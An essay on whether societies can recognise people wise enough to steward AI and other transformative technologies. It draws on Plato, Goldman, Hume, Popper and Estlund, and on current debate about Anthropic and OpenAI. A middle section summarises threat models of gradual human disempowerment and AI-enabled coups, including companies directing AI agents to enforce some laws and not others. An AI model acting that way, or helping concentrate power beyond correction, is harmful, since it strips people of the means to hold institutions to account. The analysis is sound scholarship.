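# Can Humans Identify People Wise Enough to Steward a Technology That Transforms All Institutions?

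## What the question asks

The stewardship of a powerful technology, a subject in ethics and political philosophy, concerns whether a society can trust any person or group with decisions that affect everyone, and how it would find the right people. A steward is a person or body that holds decisive power over something on behalf of others, as a daughter does when she has power of attorney over her father's savings. A civilisational decision is one that affects most people, including later generations, and is hard to reverse. A village makes a similar decision on a small scale when it votes to flood its valley for a reservoir, because the flood affects all the residents and their grandchildren, and draining the reservoir later would not restore the village.

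The usual example today is artificial intelligence (AI), where people are already debating the question. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that a share-offering document published in 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes the company's seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz asked in the New Yorker whether people can trust Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that people close to him had privately wondered the same.

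### Four questions in one

Asking whether humans can identify someone wise enough sounds like asking one thing. It is really four, and an answer to one of them settles little about the rest:

- Existence: is anyone wise enough?
- Recognition: could other people tell who it is?
- Constancy: would that person stay wise once in power?
- Authority: would wisdom give that person a right to decide for everyone else?

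Whether anyone is wise enough to steward such a technology depends on what wisdom is and how much of it the task requires. Wisdom here means good judgement about what matters and about what to do under uncertainty, combined with concern for other people's interests. Many families have an aunt everyone calls before deciding whether a frail parent should move into a home. She may know far less medicine than the doctor, but she knows what the parent cares about, admits that nobody can predict the next year, and isn't hoping to get the house.

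The definition has to include concern for others, because good judgement alone would also describe an able tyrant. The mathematician John von Neumann left it out. In a 1955 essay on whether humanity could survive its own technology, he held that nobody could write a complete recipe in advance and that one could specify only "the human qualities required: patience, flexibility, intelligence". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the essay at length and adds an argument that makes the omission look serious. It argues that the most important thing about a superintelligent machine is how much power it gives to an operator or to itself, and that even a perfectly obedient one could do enormous damage in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

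If Nielsen is right, the wisdom a steward needs grows with the power the technology confers, so somebody who runs a hospital well may fall far short. How wise is wise enough also depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a race between firms or states that nobody controls, a moderately wise steward could be an improvement and still make terrible mistakes.

Taken literally, the question asks whether people can recognise sufficient wisdom in others. The people choosing may lack the wisdom they are looking for, a worry philosophers have raised since antiquity. Two terms from the study of testing, base rate and validity, help make the difficulty precise. Suppose sixty people answer a couple's advertisement for a babysitter, and three of them would do the job really well. The base rate is the share of candidates who have the desired quality, here 3 in 60, or 5 per cent. The couple interview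 all sixty and give each a score. The validity of the interview is the correlation between those scores and how well each applicant would look after the child. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, 1 means they predict it exactly, and real tests fall somewhere between. The lower the base rate, the higher the validity must be before the couple can be confident that the top-scoring applicant would do the job really well.

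A town could in principle work out both numbers for babysitters by keeping records. Doing the same for civilisational decisions seems much harder, because measuring validity takes many cases with known outcomes, and decisions of this size are few and their effects take generations to appear.

The babysitter also has the child for only four hours, whereas a steward may hold power for decades and so needs constancy. Power may change people, and a person whose judgement suits one decade may be out of their depth in the next. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argued that ordinary shareholders will need faith that the company's seven founders "will always do the right thing for humanity". "Always" is a demanding standard, and a good record before the appointment is only indirect evidence that someone will meet it.

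Authority differs from the other three because it is a moral question that no test or experiment could settle. A woman may have far better judgement about money than the family next door and still have no right to run their bank account. If the same is true of whole societies, identifying the wisest person alive would give a society an excellent adviser, but that person's wisdom would not give them the right to govern it.

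Different answers call for different remedies. A society that thinks nobody is wise enough should stop refining its tests and try to reduce the power on offer. One that thinks wise people exist but doubts it can identify them should worry that its search rewards traits mistaken for wisdom, such as confidence. If the problem is what power does to people, short terms of office may matter more than good appointments. Anyone who wants to give a chosen person decisive power, however, needs a yes to all four questions, and moderate doubts compound. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that wise people exist, 80 per cent sure that others can recognise them if they do, and 80 per cent sure that those recognised would stay wise in power should be only about 51 per cent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even before considering the moral question.

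### A technology that changes its own correctors

Societies seldom rely so heavily on character. Selection means getting good decisions by choosing good people, as the couple do when they read a babysitter's references. A check is any rule or body that can block, correct or remove a decision-maker. The couple's checks include a neighbour with a spare key, a telephone call at nine, and the freedom never to hire that sitter again. Good checks make up for a good deal of poor selection. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents separate institutions, checks and balances and judicial review as the law's response to human fallibility. Elections, markets and the press serve a similar purpose, since voters can remove a bad minister, customers can leave a bad firm, and reporters can find out what either has hidden. A society with these safeguards can manage without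 knowing in advance who is wise, as long as it can recognise poor decision-makers afterwards.

Voters and institutions can correct an official's bad decision when they are independent of it. A mayor who builds a bad bridge faces the same voters under the same rules as if the bridge were sound. A technology that transforms all institutions removes that independence. Whoever decides how to build it, and who may use it for what, also helps decide how courts work, what voters read, who earns money and who carries weapons. A bad decision can therefore weaken the institutions that would have corrected it, which makes the next bad decision harder to stop.

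*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how AI could do this. It distinguishes two ways people keep large institutions roughly in line with what they want. The explicit way is through voting, boycotts, strikes and choosing what to buy. The implicit way, which the paper suggests may well be more important, comes from institutions' need for people. Institutions serve people partly because they cannot run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so firms tend to produce what working people want. If machines did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want, even if no law changed.

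For governments, Kulveit and colleagues trace the same loss through three channels:

- Tax. A state that lives on the taxes of its citizens has reason to educate them and to keep them productive. One that lives on taxing AI profits has less. The precedent is the "rentier state", which lives largely on oil or similar revenue and can afford to be less responsive to its population.
- Force. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government cannot safely brutalise the population they come from. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. The report *AI-enabled coups* starts from the same observation, that even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power.
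- Law. If AI systems come to draft and interpret legislation, the law may grow too complicated for citizens to use against the state.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes how companies that develop AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) could direct those agents to enforce some laws and ignore others, to suit their business. People who wanted to challenge a law might face sanctions before they could argue their case in court. A steward who controlled the agents would then have some control over whether a judge ever heard a complaint against the steward.

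Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that institutions can be relied on to correct one another, with governments stepping in when markets go wrong and the public stepping in when governments do. First, institutions can influence one another for the worse as easily as for the better; the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Second, relying on a healthy institution to fix a failing one puts the healthy one under strain. A government that protects people's livelihoods against automation, for example, gives firms a motive to capture it. Third, the incentive to replace people with machines is much the same in every institution. This last reason seems the strongest. Several checks are better than one mainly because they are unlikely to fail together, and a shared incentive makes it more likely that they will.

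Technologies have changed how governments work before. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places AI in a series of technologies that includes the printing press and the internet, and notes that some of the changes they brought strengthened democratic life while others opened it to manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues respond that institutions still depended on people after every earlier upheaval, which limited how far they could drift. That distinction is reasonable, but it rests on a forecast that AI will end this dependence. Nobody has observed a state that can do without its people, and even oil states, the closest evidence available, still need soldiers and clerks.

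AI could also make correctors stronger. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that American courts and Congress often lack the expertise to judge whether a government agency decided well, and that they could get it cheaply by asking an AI system. A court with such a system might catch errors it now misses. But the people who build the system decide whether it gives judges accurate and complete information about them. So whether the technology helps or harms the correctors depends a good deal on the steward they are supposed to correct.

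Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that AI erodes the rule of law, universities and the free press. Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* stresses that, on their account, this mostly happens when AI systems work as intended. The thesis is contested. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, commended the paper's focus but warned that even readers unenthusiastic about AI may find a lot to disagree with. If Hartzog and Silbey are even partly right, a steward with excellent motives could unknowingly dismantle the institutions that correct mistakes, so being "wise enough" has to include foreseeing that risk.

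Competition poses a further problem for the idea of a steward. The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without anyone planning it. Firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not, so a wise company head who held back would fall behind. A steward could stop this only with enough power to overrule the competition, and that much power would make the steward hard to correct.

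### A person, a group or a procedure

A society can entrust a transformative technology to one person, to a group, or to rules that any competent person could carry out, and the four questions change depending on which it chooses. A widow who wants to leave money for her grandchildren has the same options. She can ask one trusted son to manage it, ask her three children to manage it jointly, or write rules into her will that any competent solicitor could carry out, such as a fixed sum each year for school fees and the rest when the grandchildren turn twenty-five.

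Entrusting the technology to one person means relying on that person's character and mind, and on a successor when that person dies. Farrow and Marantz asked about this kind of trust. Anthropic, in its document, instead claims that a group is fit. Members of a group can restrain each other, which helps with constancy. But three children who each judge well may still decide badly together, because they quarrel or defer to the eldest. Groups also recruit, so trusting one for the long run means trusting members who have not yet been chosen, and the judgement of those who will choose them.

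A procedure, such as trial by jury, is a set of rules for reaching decisions or for choosing who makes them. With a procedure, nobody in particular has to be wise. The question of existence becomes whether any design can get good decisions from fairly ordinary people, and the question of constancy becomes whether those who live under the rules can bend or rewrite them. Drafting and applying the rules still takes wisdom, but this is an improvement because many people can inspect a draft before it binds anyone, which they can't do with a person's character. Procedures are also institutions, so a technology that transforms all institutions will transform them too. Most real arrangements mix all three, with named people working in a group under rules.

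The evidence on these questions comes from philosophical argument, the mathematics of selection, psychological tests, experiments on leadership and power, statistical studies of rulers, and historical and current cases such as nuclear weapons, constitutions and the companies now building AI.

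## Whether people who lack wisdom can recognise it

Philosophical argument bears most directly on the recognition problem, which is the difficulty of telling who is wise when one is not wise oneself. People face a mild version of this problem whenever they hire a plumber, because anyone who could judge the work could probably have done it themselves.

### The doctor and the quack

Plato, in *Charmides*, gave an early statement of the problem. In the dialogue Socrates questions a man named Critias about *sophrosyne*, a Greek word that Benjamin Jowett's translation, in Standard Ebooks' *Charmides*, renders sometimes as "temperance" and sometimes as "wisdom". Critias proposes that it is knowledge of knowledge: whoever has it can tell what he and other people really know. Socrates asks how such a person would tell a real doctor from a quack, and reasons roughly like this:

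1. People know health through medicine, harmony through music and building through the builder's craft. Nobody knows any of these just by knowing about knowledge.
2. So a person who has only knowledge of knowledge could tell that a doctor knows something, but not what.
3. To find out whether the doctor knows medicine, an examiner has to look at what medicine is about, which is health and disease, and ask whether the doctor's statements are true and his treatments right.
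4. Only someone who knows medicine can answer either question.
5. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a quack, and craftsmen in general can recognise only others in their own craft.

Socrates also describes what people lose if he is right. Members of a household or city who could recognise knowledge would give each task to someone who understood it, and would live without error. A society looking for a steward wants something very similar.

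A later passage lets us extend the argument to wisdom itself. Socrates and Critias agree there that medicine, shoemaking and generalship do people good only with the help of knowledge of good and evil. If good and evil are a subject of their own, as health and disease are, the fourth step applies to them too, and only someone who already knows good from evil could examine a person who claims to. Plato doesn't draw this conclusion explicitly, but it follows easily.

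The fourth step is the weak one. A patient who can't judge whether her doctor is right about her kidneys can still tell whether she recovers.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem to the *Charmides* and asks what a novice can do when two supposed experts disagree. His novice has no opinions on the subject that she is willing to rely on, and no time to become an expert, so she has to judge the experts instead of their claims. She could use five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side offers, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

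Deciding whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would be a hard test for all five. The decision would affect everyone, and later generations might have to keep spraying, because the warming would return if they stopped.

Experts argue mostly from claims that Goldman calls esoteric, which only experts can check. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, which is a modest sign that the first knows more. But quick, smooth answers may only reflect good coaching, and both sides in a dispute over spraying the planet could afford the best coaches.

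Agreement from other experts seems to be stronger evidence, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it is. Suppose an adviser would call spraying safe 80 per cent of the time if it were safe, and 40 per cent of the time if it were not. If she says it is safe, the odds that it is safe double (0.8 ÷ 0.4). A second adviser who is equally reliable, and who reached the same view independently, doubles them again. But if the second adviser repeats the first 90 per cent of the time, whether she is right or wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9, which is 1, so the novice learns nothing from it. On this reasoning, a thousand devoted followers of a guru add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and thinks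 his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, Goldman's warning matters for new technologies, where the few people who understand the subject often share teachers, data and funders.

Goldman treats third-party appraisals, such as degrees, licences and ratings, as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A certificate's reliability therefore depends on the judgement of the people who issue it. No existing body has seen enough civilisational decisions to certify anyone as qualified to make them.

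Interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The comparison works because some of the researchers had no stake in the drug, whereas everyone has a stake in the climate. A novice will also find it much harder to notice a bias shared by a whole field than a payment to one person.

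Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and he also uses them to answer Plato's fourth step. Laypeople may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. Few people alive in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether there is one. People who know no astronomy can therefore recognise that an astronomer who correctly predicts many eclipses knows something others don't.

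Civilisational decisions weaken this kind of evidence more than any other kind, because they are few and their results come late. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) recounts the political theorist Robert Dahl's view that no identifiable group has demonstrated the competence it would need to rule as guardians. Luck is also harder to rule out. Goldman points out that a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to guess the right one. But big public decisions are often yes-or-no choices, and if a hundred advisers guessed the answers to three yes-or-no questions, about twelve would get all three right.

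### Why moral judgement is harder to check

A woman asks two friends whether she should tell her dying father that her brother is in prison. One says yes and the other says no. She tells him, and he spends his last week upset. The advice to tell him may have been bad, or he may have been owed the truth even though it upset him. When a mechanic gives bad advice, the car doesn't start, but nothing that happens after she tells her father will settle which friend was right.

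In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen attributes the difference to how a subject connects to things ordinary people can check. Anyone can see whether a mechanic has fixed a car. Hardly anyone can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if outsiders can't judge its results and no subject they can judge depends on it. He thinks morality is one of the most likely examples.

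In 2007 Michael Cholbi set out the "credentials problem", which Nguyen examines at length. It arises when someone needs a guide on such an island. Cholbi grants that there may be moral experts, people who very reliably give correct moral advice. But he argues that someone who can't work out what is right in a hard case can't tell good advice about it from bad. Asking for the adviser's reasons doesn't help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes the same ability, and Cholbi thinks anyone with that ability doesn't need the adviser. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), he argues that moral expertise is partly knowledge of the correct or best moral theory. If so, a novice may also have to know which theory that is to recognise an expert.

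According to biounethical's *Are there moral experts*, Sarah McGrath holds that moral expertise is in principle no more problematic than other kinds, but that moral experts are especially hard to identify. In a passage that Nguyen quotes, she writes that "we possess no analogue to an eye exam" for finding out whose moral vision is sound. People who disagree about almost everything will accept the same eye chart. Psychologists have tried to build tests of wisdom.

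McGrath also pointed out that moral deference seems odd. People readily believe a mechanic about an engine, but most people would think someone had missed something if they came to believe euthanasia was wrong purely because a friend said so. If some people really do know more about morality, it isn't obvious why deferring to them should seem odd. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that deferring on moral questions looks suspicious in the same way as deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, reply that the case against moral deference looks stronger than it is because philosophers concentrate on overall verdicts about what is right. It does seem sensible to trust an experienced nurse about what patients find humiliating, but a steward would be making overall verdicts for everyone.

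Cholbi's conclusion is too strong because, as Nguyen points out, hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. Most people have some moral sense, along with blind spots, and can use the judgement they have to find a friend who sees what they miss. This helps each person find their own adviser, but a society choosing a steward needs a method that both its conservatives and its liberals will accept. Nguyen thinks such a method is impossible for morality, so long as morality is a cognitive island and people disagree about it substantially. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, found that even philosophers differed on what moral expertise consists of, though the vast majority believed in it.

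### Judging results, ruling people out and asking someone a little wiser

People can often judge results without the skill that produced them. In one of Nguyen's examples, passengers trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. A would-be steward's visible results come mostly from smaller decisions. For example, a hospital director might be able to show that fewer patients died in her hospital than in similar ones nearby.

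That evidence depends heavily on the similar hospitals. Goldman's novices likewise notice that a repaired system recovers faster than untreated ones. Voters would have no untreated second planet for comparison, so they would see the weather after spraying but never the weather they would have had without it. Judging a steward by smaller decisions also assumes that the skill carries over, which is plausible from one hospital to another but much less so from a hospital to the climate. All such judgements require that outsiders can still tell how well someone has done. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made this ability a condition for trusting an authority on its track record, and Rost argues that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people would threaten it.

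Ruling people out is easier than picking the right person, because one clear lie is much stronger evidence against a candidate than one wise remark is in their favour. Anybody can also check many of the disqualifying facts, such as a forged degree or an undisclosed payment. People may be able to rule out candidates for some moral failings too. Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains McGrath's argument that people should treat those who disagree with them on moral matters as equally good judges, since nobody has an independent way to tell who is better. Ben Sherman replies in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably reject that view on those issues. If he is right, people can recognise some moral errors without an independent test of who judges better, although their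 opponents may be just as confident of having spotted one.

Even good screening can leave mostly unsuitable candidates. Suppose the couple looking for a babysitter can rule out forty of their sixty applicants without losing any of the three really good ones. The share of good applicants rises from 5 to 15 per cent, but seventeen of the remaining twenty are still wrong for the job. Anyone who hides their faults well also gets through. Screening also fails when the people doing it share the fault. A slaveholding society would probably have ruled out abolitionists as cranks and kept the respectable slaveholders.

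A more ambitious idea is to build on people's ability to recognise someone slightly wiser than themselves. Nguyen argues from examples that people can do this using only their own judgement, even though they might seem bound to count every disagreement as the other person's mistake. An adviser keeps raising arguments that his student hadn't thought of, and the student, after considering them, usually finds them better than his own. A friend explains someone's moral intuitions more clearly than that person can. In both cases, people have good reason to rate the other person above themselves.

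This suggests a chain of nominations. Each resident of a town names someone a little wiser, the people named do the same, and so on until the same few names keep coming up. Goldman describes something similar for experts. Once novices have verified a few experts by their track records, those few can vouch for others whom the novices could not have assessed themselves.

Unlike Goldman's chain, a chain of moral nominations doesn't start with people whose results outsiders have checked, and its errors build up. If each nomination has a 90 per cent chance of going to someone wiser, the chance that five in a row do is about 59 per cent. One bad choice also makes the next more likely to be bad. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. For example, a racist picks a more fanatical racist as his moral guide, and the guide makes him worse. This can happen even if nobody in the chain is lazy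 or dishonest. Skilled manipulators can also exploit the chain, because they too leave people feeling that their old opinions were naive.

A town could guard against this by starting many chains from very different people. If the chains led to the same person, that would be good evidence, provided they were independent in Goldman's sense and people weren't all just naming someone famous. But if Nguyen is right that people with different moral outlooks will trust different experts, the chains may never lead to the same person.

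### Two advisers on one island

Ruth, a former school bus driver, chairs the council of a small island where rabbits destroy £100,000 worth of crops a year. An ecologist named Hale wants to release stoats, which he says will eat the rabbits. Another ecologist, Marsh, says the stoats will hunt the island's seabirds, which nest on the ground and are easier to catch, and leave most of the rabbits alone. Once the stoats are loose they will breed, and nobody will be able to catch them all.

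Ruth can't assess the ecology, so she looks into the two ecologists, Hale and Marsh. Both argue well and have doctorates. Four colleagues support Hale, but three of them trained under him and use his data, so she gives those three very little weight. Hale would earn a fee for running the release, and he told the council so at the start. Ruth phones the six other islands he has advised and learns that rabbit numbers fell on five. None of the six had seabirds to lose, so his record is much weaker evidence on the point where Marsh disagrees with him. Nothing she finds rules out either ecologist, and she ends up about 70 per cent sure that Hale is right.

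If the council could undo the release, being 70 per cent sure of Hale might be enough. Since it can't, Ruth works out the cost of waiting. Suppose a two-year trial on an uninhabited islet with its own rabbits and nesting birds would settle the question. If Hale is right, waiting costs two years of crops, or £200,000. Releasing the stoats now has a 70 per cent chance of saving £200,000, which is worth £140,000 on average, and a 30 per cent chance of destroying the seabird colony. The two balance if the colony is worth about £470,000 (£140,000 ÷ 0.3). If Ruth thinks the birds are worth more than that, she should wait. If she were 90 per cent sure of Hale, the figure would be £1.8 million.

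Neither ecologist's record shows that they know what the colony is worth, and islanders who disagree about that may well disagree about whom to ask. But because of the trial, Ruth doesn't have to trust either ecologist about the stoats. Anyone with binoculars will be able to see who was right before the council does anything irreversible. A government deciding whether to spray the atmosphere could also run small trials, which might show how the particles behave. But they couldn't show what decades of spraying would do to rainfall or to relations between countries, and the planet would keep warming while the government waited.

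## Whether wisdom would give anyone the right to decide

If the islanders had found someone who knew both what stoats do and what a seabird colony is worth, they would still have had to decide whether that person should be allowed to overrule them. Plato argued that the wise should rule, but he later explained why it would be unsafe to let anyone rule without limits.

### Plato's navigator and Plato's laws

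In Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates claims that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy. He describes a philosopher as truthful, brave, quick to learn and uninterested in money. His friend Adeimantus objects that most people who spend too long on philosophy turn into cranks, and that even the best of them become useless to their cities. Socrates agrees that the best philosophers are useless to their cities, and explains why with a story about a ship.

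Plato describes a ship whose master is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The master stands for the people of Athens. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they insist that nobody can teach it. Some drug the master, take over the ship and eat its stores. They call whoever is best at getting hold of the helm a great navigator. The real navigator studies the seasons, the stars and the winds, and the sailors dismiss him as a star-gazer and a babbler.

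Plato argues that governing, like steering a ship, takes knowledge that few people have, and that those few should be in charge. The comparison with steering is the argument's weak point, because a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the owner or the passengers usually choose which port. Plato answers that philosophers know what is good, so they also know which port is right. His answer depends on such knowledge existing and, as the *Charmides* suggested, on other people being able to tell who has it, which the sailors in his own story can't do.

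Plato's *Laws* is a later and more cautious work. In R. G. Bury's 1926 translation, an unnamed Athenian lists seven claims that people make to rule others. He thinks the most important is the claim of the wise to rule those without understanding, but parents, the well-born, the old, slave-owners, the strong and the winners of a lottery also have claims. The claims conflict, and these conflicts split cities into factions.

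The Athenian also warns against giving anything more power than it can bear, such as too much sail to a ship or too much authority to a person. He says that a young ruler who holds the highest position and answers to nobody will lose his judgement. The early kings of Argos and Messene swore to respect limits on their power but broke their oaths. He thinks Sparta lasted because it divided power among two kings, twenty-eight elders and a board of officials called ephors.

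Later he drops the reference to youth. Plato has him tell a myth in which the god Cronos put spirits in charge of human cities because he knew that no human being could control everything without becoming proud and unjust. Similarly, people herd goats themselves rather than putting a goat in charge. He says that cities without such spirits should obey the law, and that their officials should serve it.

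The fullest statement comes in a preface to the laws on wounding, where Plato's Athenian describes two difficulties. It is hard to see that politics should serve the public interest, and a person who did see it would still begin to put himself first once he had power and answered to nobody. The Athenian adds that someone born able to resist this would need no laws over him, because no law is mightier than knowledge. But he says such a nature exists "nowhere at all, except in small degree", so he settles for law, which he calls second best because it can't foresee every case.

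Of the four questions, Plato lost confidence on constancy but kept his view of authority. He still thought real wisdom would entitle someone to rule, and even in the *Laws* he hoped that great power and wisdom might one day meet in the same person. So his argument can't restrain people who are convinced they have found such a person, as a leader's followers often are.

### Aristotle on crowds and rules

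Aristotle, Plato's student, questions whether the wise few judge better than everyone else together. In the *Politics* he compares an assembly to a feast to which many people bring dishes, which can be better than a dinner that one person provides. Each citizen has some good sense, and together they may notice more than an expert would. He considers the objection that only doctors can judge doctors, and replies that the people who use a product sometimes judge it better than its maker. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guests judge a meal better than the cook. He concludes that ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account, though he wouldn't let them hold the highest offices.

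He admits that this won't be true of every crowd. His argument also assumes that the judges have lived in the house, but most of the people who will live with a civilisational decision are born after it is made.

Aristotle then asks whether the best man or the best laws should govern. Laws are general, while a wise ruler can adapt to the case in front of him. In Egypt, he reports, doctors who changed the standard treatment before the fourth day did so at their own risk, a rule that presumably harmed some patients. But friendship and anger can distort a ruler's judgment, which is a reason to prefer laws. Similarly, a patient who suspected his doctor of taking a bribe to kill him would rather rely on the textbook. Aristotle also thinks a large group is harder to corrupt than a small one, as a large amount of water is harder to foul than a little. He would therefore use good laws to decide whatever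 they can and leave the rest to people.

Aristotle makes the same exception as Plato, and neither denies that enough wisdom would carry a right to rule. If one man surpassed all the others in virtue beyond comparison, Aristotle thinks it would be wrong to banish him or make him take turns ruling, and the others should gladly obey him as king for life.

### Governing as if everyone were a knave

David Hume thought that people who design a government should assume that those who will run it are knaves, meaning people who care only about their own interests. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he endorses the maxim that "every man must be supposed a knave", but finds it strange that this could be true in politics when most people are not in fact knaves.

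Checking everyone can make sense even when most people are honest. Suppose one cashier in twenty would steal £10,000 a year if nobody counted the till, and counting costs £200 a year per cashier. Without counting, the shop would lose an average of £500 a year per cashier (£10,000 ÷ 20), so it should count every cashier's till.

Hume's own explanation is that people will do things for their party that they would be ashamed to do for themselves, because their colleagues approve and they learn to ignore their opponents. A group also decides by majority, so if self-interest moves 51 members of a senate of 100, it determines what the whole senate does. This is a serious problem for anyone who would entrust a technology to a committee of mostly decent people.

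Hume thought character mattered. He ends the essay by observing that the powers of the British Crown might be too great for one king and too small for another, depending on his ambition and ability. Nobody can set the right amount of power for a single person without knowing who that person will be.

Alexander Hamilton, one of the founders of the United States, later repeated the maxim in words he took from Hume's essay. But the Federalist papers, which he wrote with James Madison and John Jay to persuade New York to ratify the American constitution, ask for good character as well. *Federalist No. 57*, by Hamilton or Madison, holds that a constitution should first find rulers with the most wisdom to see the common good and the most virtue to pursue it, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. It gives five reasons to expect that members of the House of Representatives would stay loyal:

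- Voters will tend to choose people with some merit.
- Those people will feel grateful, at least for a while.
- Their vanity will attach them to a system that honours them.
- They will soon face another election.
- They and their friends will have to live under the laws they make.

*The Federalist 51* (1788), published under the shared pen name Publius, explains what to do when all this fails. It calls dependence on the people the main control on government, but adds that experience has shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". It proposes giving each branch the legal means to resist the others, and giving its members personal reasons to use them, so that one official's ambition checks another's.

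The two main safeguards in Federalist No. 57, elections and making representatives live under their own laws, depend on the effects of a decision arriving fairly soon. A representative who votes for a bad tax has to pay it the next year and face the voters the year after, but one who approves something that causes harm sixty years later will probably escape both the harm and the voters' judgment of it.

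### Popper's different question

Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher, went further than Hume and argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that people since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule. In The Economist's *From the archives*, he complains that even Karl Marx still asked this question and only changed the candidates to workers and capitalists. Popper wanted to ask instead how to arrange institutions so that "even incompetent and dishonest rulers cannot do too much harm", as Belangia quotes him in *Plato contra Popper on ‘Who should rule?’*.

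In chapter 7 of the book, he argues that rulers have seldom been better than average, morally or intellectually, and have often been worse. Since no known method reliably finds good rulers, he thinks it sensible to prepare for bad ones while trying to get good ones. Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016) points out that the old question also assumes that ultimate power has to lie somewhere. Most societies have several centres of power that partly conflict, and none of them needs to get its way every time.

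Popper was especially doubtful about letting wise leaders choose their successors. He thought intellectual excellence depends on willingness to criticise, and that people in authority tend to choose those who agree with them. If he was right, a line of stewards who each appointed the next would become less wise over time, even if the first was excellent.

Popper cared most about whether people can remove a government without bloodshed. The blog post *Who Should Decide?* (2010) applies this to voting systems. It suggests that people who want each party to have seats in proportion to its votes are still asking who should rule, whereas Popper would judge a system by how well it limits the damage that bad governments do.

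Popper's question doesn't entirely replace the old one, because people also staff the checks on rulers. He accepted this, and compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design. Somebody still has to choose the judges and auditors, but those jobs are easier than ruling. An auditor has to notice that money is missing, but doesn't have to know how to run the company. Popper's approach therefore reduces the amount of wisdom a society has to find, though the society still has to recognize the people who have it.

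Timing is a more serious difficulty. Removing bad rulers works well when they do their damage gradually, but voting out a council that flooded a valley doesn't restore the valley. When a decision can't be undone, a check has to work beforehand, through a veto or a delay, and vetoes have drawbacks too.

Suppose the village requires five officials to agree before it floods anything. Each of them, judging independently, approves 90 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones. Together they let through only about 0.2 per cent of the bad plans (0.3⁵), but they also approve only 59 per cent of the good ones. If the village can manage without a reservoir, the added protection is well worth the loss of some good plans. If its wells are running dry and people will leave permanently, rejecting four good plans in ten could be the worse mistake. Somebody has to judge which error matters more,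 and Popper hoped to depend on this sort of judgement as little as possible.

### Being right and being in charge

Modern philosophers have returned to Plato's question under the name of epistocracy, which means rule by those with more knowledge or better judgement. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), divides the case for it into three claims:

1. Some political decisions really are better than others.
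2. Some people know better than others which ones they are.
3. Their knowledge gives them a right to rule everyone else.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. His reply to an expert who claims authority is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose twelve households jointly own a block of flats with a leaking roof, and one resident is a structural engineer. She is right about how to repair it, but that doesn't explain why the others must pay for the repair she chooses.

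Estlund holds that nobody has authority over others without a justification that all reasonable people could accept. People can reasonably reject almost any claim that a group knows best, because the group may share biases that nobody has found a way to measure. If most university graduates come from comfortable families, for example, giving graduates extra power could make decisions worse even though they know more. The quality of decisions still matters to Estlund, who defends democracy partly on the ground that it does better than choosing at random, in a way that all reasonable people could accept.

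It is hard to decide who counts as reasonable. Someone has to say which objections matter, and an epistocrat could claim that anyone who rejects obvious expertise is unreasonable. Estlund also allows that people can be under an authority they never accepted. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. He refuses, but Estlund thinks he still has to obey, because refusing was wrong. A would-be steward might say that a coming catastrophe puts the whole world in that passenger's position. But the passenger can see the wreckage, and the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive. A steward who asks for decades of power because of a danger that only experts can see has a much weaker claim.

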